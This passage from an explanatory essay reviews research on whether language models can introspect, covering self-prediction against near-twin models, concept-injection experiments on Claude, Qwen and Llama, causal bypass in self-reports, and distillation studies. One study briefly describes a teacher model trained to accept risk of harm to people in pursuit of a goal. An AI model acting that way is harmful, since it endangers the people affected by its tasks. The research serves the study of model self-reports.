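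They tested what the models could report about their knowledge of grammar. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ that differed slightly, they measured a model's underlying preference as

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them more closely than they matched a near-twin's.

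Across 294 pairs of sentences, a model's statements matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Even the correlations with its own probabilities were weak, at most 0.25. The more alike two models were, the better one's statements tended to match the other's probabilities, but being the same model did not improve the match any further. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next in a text, had the same result.

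Song and colleagues suggest that similarity might also explain the advantage that Binder and colleagues found, but they didn't repeat that experiment. Their own test also has a weakness, because a model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" well from what it has read about grammar, without consulting its probabilities.

The similarity and self-simulation explanations can both be right. If a model predicts its own answer by working it out, a near-twin can predict that answer almost as well by working out its own. The original's advantage should then shrink as the other model becomes more like it. On this view, any system that behaves similarly enough to the original can have the same knowledge of it.

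### The lightweight definition of introspection

Researchers also disagree about what a model would have to do to count as introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

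Comșa and Shanahan consider two cases of possible introspection in Google's Gemini. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. They don't count this as introspection, because the model was almost certainly imitating human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting. At a low temperature, Gemini noted that its responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the report through its effect on the text.

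In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this includes too much. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can now report correctly that you have a fever, but you haven't introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

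They also repeated the temperature test with four other models. When prompted to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always labelled their temperature high, whatever the setting, and when prompted to write a factual one, they labelled it low. Their estimates of their own temperature were no more accurate than their estimates of another model's, and neither were better than chance.

The stricter definition would exclude the error-counting agent, because a bystander who hears the verdicts can keep the same count just as easily and so know everything the agent knows about itself. But the agent does monitor itself, so a model that fails a test for privileged access may still be monitoring itself.

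In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova rejects the lightweight definition for other reasons. She argues that introspection requires a lasting subject, and that a language model has none, because each step of a conversation is a separate event that may happen in a different data centre. A fictional character's diary can sound introspective too, although the character doesn't exist. She also argues that when you introspect, you can't be wrong about *whose* state you have found. Gemini could be wrong about this, because it judged from a text that another system might have written. In this respect, Gemini was like JP-B4 when it looks through its camera instead of reading its elbow sensor.

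Her remaining objection is that the definition covers self-regulation in all sorts of systems that do not introspect. She is willing to call this functional self-monitoring. So even if her argument succeeds, it leaves open whether language models, or copies of them, monitor themselves.

### Injecting a concept

The temperature test failed because the text gave the answer away. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state directly. He worked with several versions of Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic. The method has four steps:

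1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", and record its activations, which are the numbers that its units compute as they process the text.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". The remaining pattern represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
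4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.

A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. Models trained only to predict text, and not to act as assistants, did no better than chance.

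Lindsey checked some less interesting explanations. An injection might make the model say yes to everything, but it did not make the model wrongly answer yes to unrelated questions more often. Injecting "bread" might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Lindsey therefore invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. The model missed most injections, though. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied detecting anything but also said that the ocean remained calm.

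In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of the model's responses and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model seems to have compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say, much as Wu and Xiao's agents compared an echo with their last message.

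Unlike a prediction test, this method could distinguish a model from an exact behavioural copy, because the copy might not respond to an injection in the same way.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, one Qwen and one Llama. Qwen reported up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

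Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses at the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "peace" for "justice". Instead, they seem to have detected that something was odd and then guessed.

Two further results suggest that a model may name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes it to talk about that concept. When the researchers made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 points and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it named the concept much less often. A model that detects an injection but names the concept because of this push would resemble the shoppers who did prefer one pair of stockings but made up the reason.

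Some of the apparent detection is also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found layers where this problem was small, but even at one of these, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so they conclude that some detection is genuine.

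An alarm without details can still be a form of self-monitoring. The error-counting agent doesn't know which of its answers were wrong either. But the alarm has to respond to the system's own state, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models' alarms do this. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection on these trials. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

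Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual. This counts against the claim that the models can tell that their activations have been changed. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring, because a strange prompt also puts the model into a strange state, so a report of something unusual may be true whether the cause is the prompt or a change to the activations. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could represent a state without representing its cause.

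Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection, requiring the model to represent its own representations. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, and they compare introspection to a program that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule could produce the report "my activations were altered" whenever some total passed a threshold. The reports might be reliable, but Singh and colleagues would not count this as monitoring the state as such. Self-simulation also fails their standard, even though it can give a model privileged access.

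### When the input is enough

Other experiments ask a model to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models a series of sentences labelled this way and asked them to label new ones. The models did well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same labels with a simple classifier called a probe. They gave it only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. The probe matched or beat the model on labels based on the main direction in which the activations varied. The team also constructed labels that still depended on the activations but no longer matched any obvious feature of the sentences. On these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more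 common label.

They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs, in which a model had to judge how strongly it held to a fact that the prompt contradicted. On the measure for the true fact, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the contradictory prompt, was right 50% of the time. These models might still have used their inner states, but the experiments provide no evidence that they did.

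In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can control their internal states when the text offers no clues. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without saying how they calculated it. The score came from a probe that measured a property of the model's activations, such as positive or negative sentiment. To raise it, the model would have had to change its internal state while its words stayed the same. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent. In one set, the probe's reading drifted upwards even when the scores were random. These results don't rule out self-monitoring, because a model could monitor a state that it can't control.

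### Looking for a shared cause

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists privileged access among the core hypotheses of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Two studies from October 2026 address the question by examining whether a model's report has the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes.

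Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character might be choosing a washing machine, with hidden preferences about noise, price and three other features. The researchers set these preferences at random, so the model could not guess them from common sense. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight the character gave to each feature. They never trained it to answer that question. The table gives correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

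| Stage of training | Choices and hidden preferences | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later version | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The two versions chose in similar ways, but only the later one could describe how it chose. A report is also an output, so the two are not behaviourally equivalent, but a builder who compared only their choices could easily mistake one for the other.

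The researchers then trained 32 matched pairs of models, each on a single character, with one model in each pair starting from the earlier version and the other from the later version. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The two patterns were more alike in the models with accurate reports, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the others, where it was 0.08. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but in the others they relied most on layer 49, which may be too late for the parts that produce reports to use the preferences. In a smaller model, the researchers got more accurate reports by training only the earlier layers, which forced it to store the preferences there.

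This is good evidence that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes, at least for simple preferences trained into a model. It isn't evidence of a separate monitor, because choices and reports may draw on the same stored preferences, just as a person can both act on a belief and state it.

An accurate self-report isn't necessarily caused by the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report low-level facts about themselves, such as how active a particular unit was at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers set the unit to a different value, the reports often failed to follow, especially for units in later layers. The models had learned to rely on other signals that usually accompanied the unit's activity. Tang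 and colleagues call this causal bypass.

If "unsure" means that a counter inside the speaker stands at 2 or 3, a device can report its state correctly without consulting the counter (causal bypass). The logging copy could have such a counter and still take its answers from the list. Its reports would be true as long as the counter worked. But if someone changed the counter from 0 to 3, the copy would still say "sure".

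Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by setting the unit to random values in some training examples and rewarding the model for reporting those values. Its reports then followed the unit much more closely and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to other positions in a text but not to units or layers outside the training.

### What training on outputs passes on

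A model trained on another's outputs can pick up more than the examples seem to contain. Engineers call this training distillation, and they call the two models the student and the teacher. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, training one to accept a risk of harm to people when that risk stood in the way of a goal, and the other to avoid it. Both teachers then answered ordinary reasoning questions about science and other subjects. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to the same questions and used them to train students built on other models.

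The students got better at answering such questions. They also picked up some of their teacher's tendency to avoid harm, although the training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows how often two of them avoided harm in test scenarios.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap | Gap without the marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points | 19.6 points |
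| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points | 9.5 points |

For the last column, Tang and Yen marked the tokens where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would have chosen differently. These made up only about 2% of tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training narrowed the gap considerably, while leaving out the same number of other tokens did not. The effect remained when another model reworded the answers.

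This is partly encouraging for someone who wants to copy a mind from its behaviour, because a student can resemble its teacher in situations that its training never covered. If the teacher's self-monitoring affects its ordinary answers, perhaps through which steps it double-checks, a student might pick up some of that self-monitoring. But Tang and Yen measured what the students chose, not how they reached their choices. The resemblance was also weaker with teachers made from another model, and it did not extend consistently to how often students refused harmful requests.

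None of these trained models is close to behaviourally equivalent to its original. After thousands of examples, GPT-4o still got about two-thirds of the questions about Llama wrong. When a trained model does badly, it may lack a means of self-monitoring that the original has, or it may simply be a poor imitation. Even an exact copy of Llama would not settle the matter, because it would give the same answers as Llama to both the ordinary requests and the questions about them. It would therefore predict Llama with Llama's own 48.5% accuracy, whether it simulated its answers, monitored itself or looked everything up in a table.
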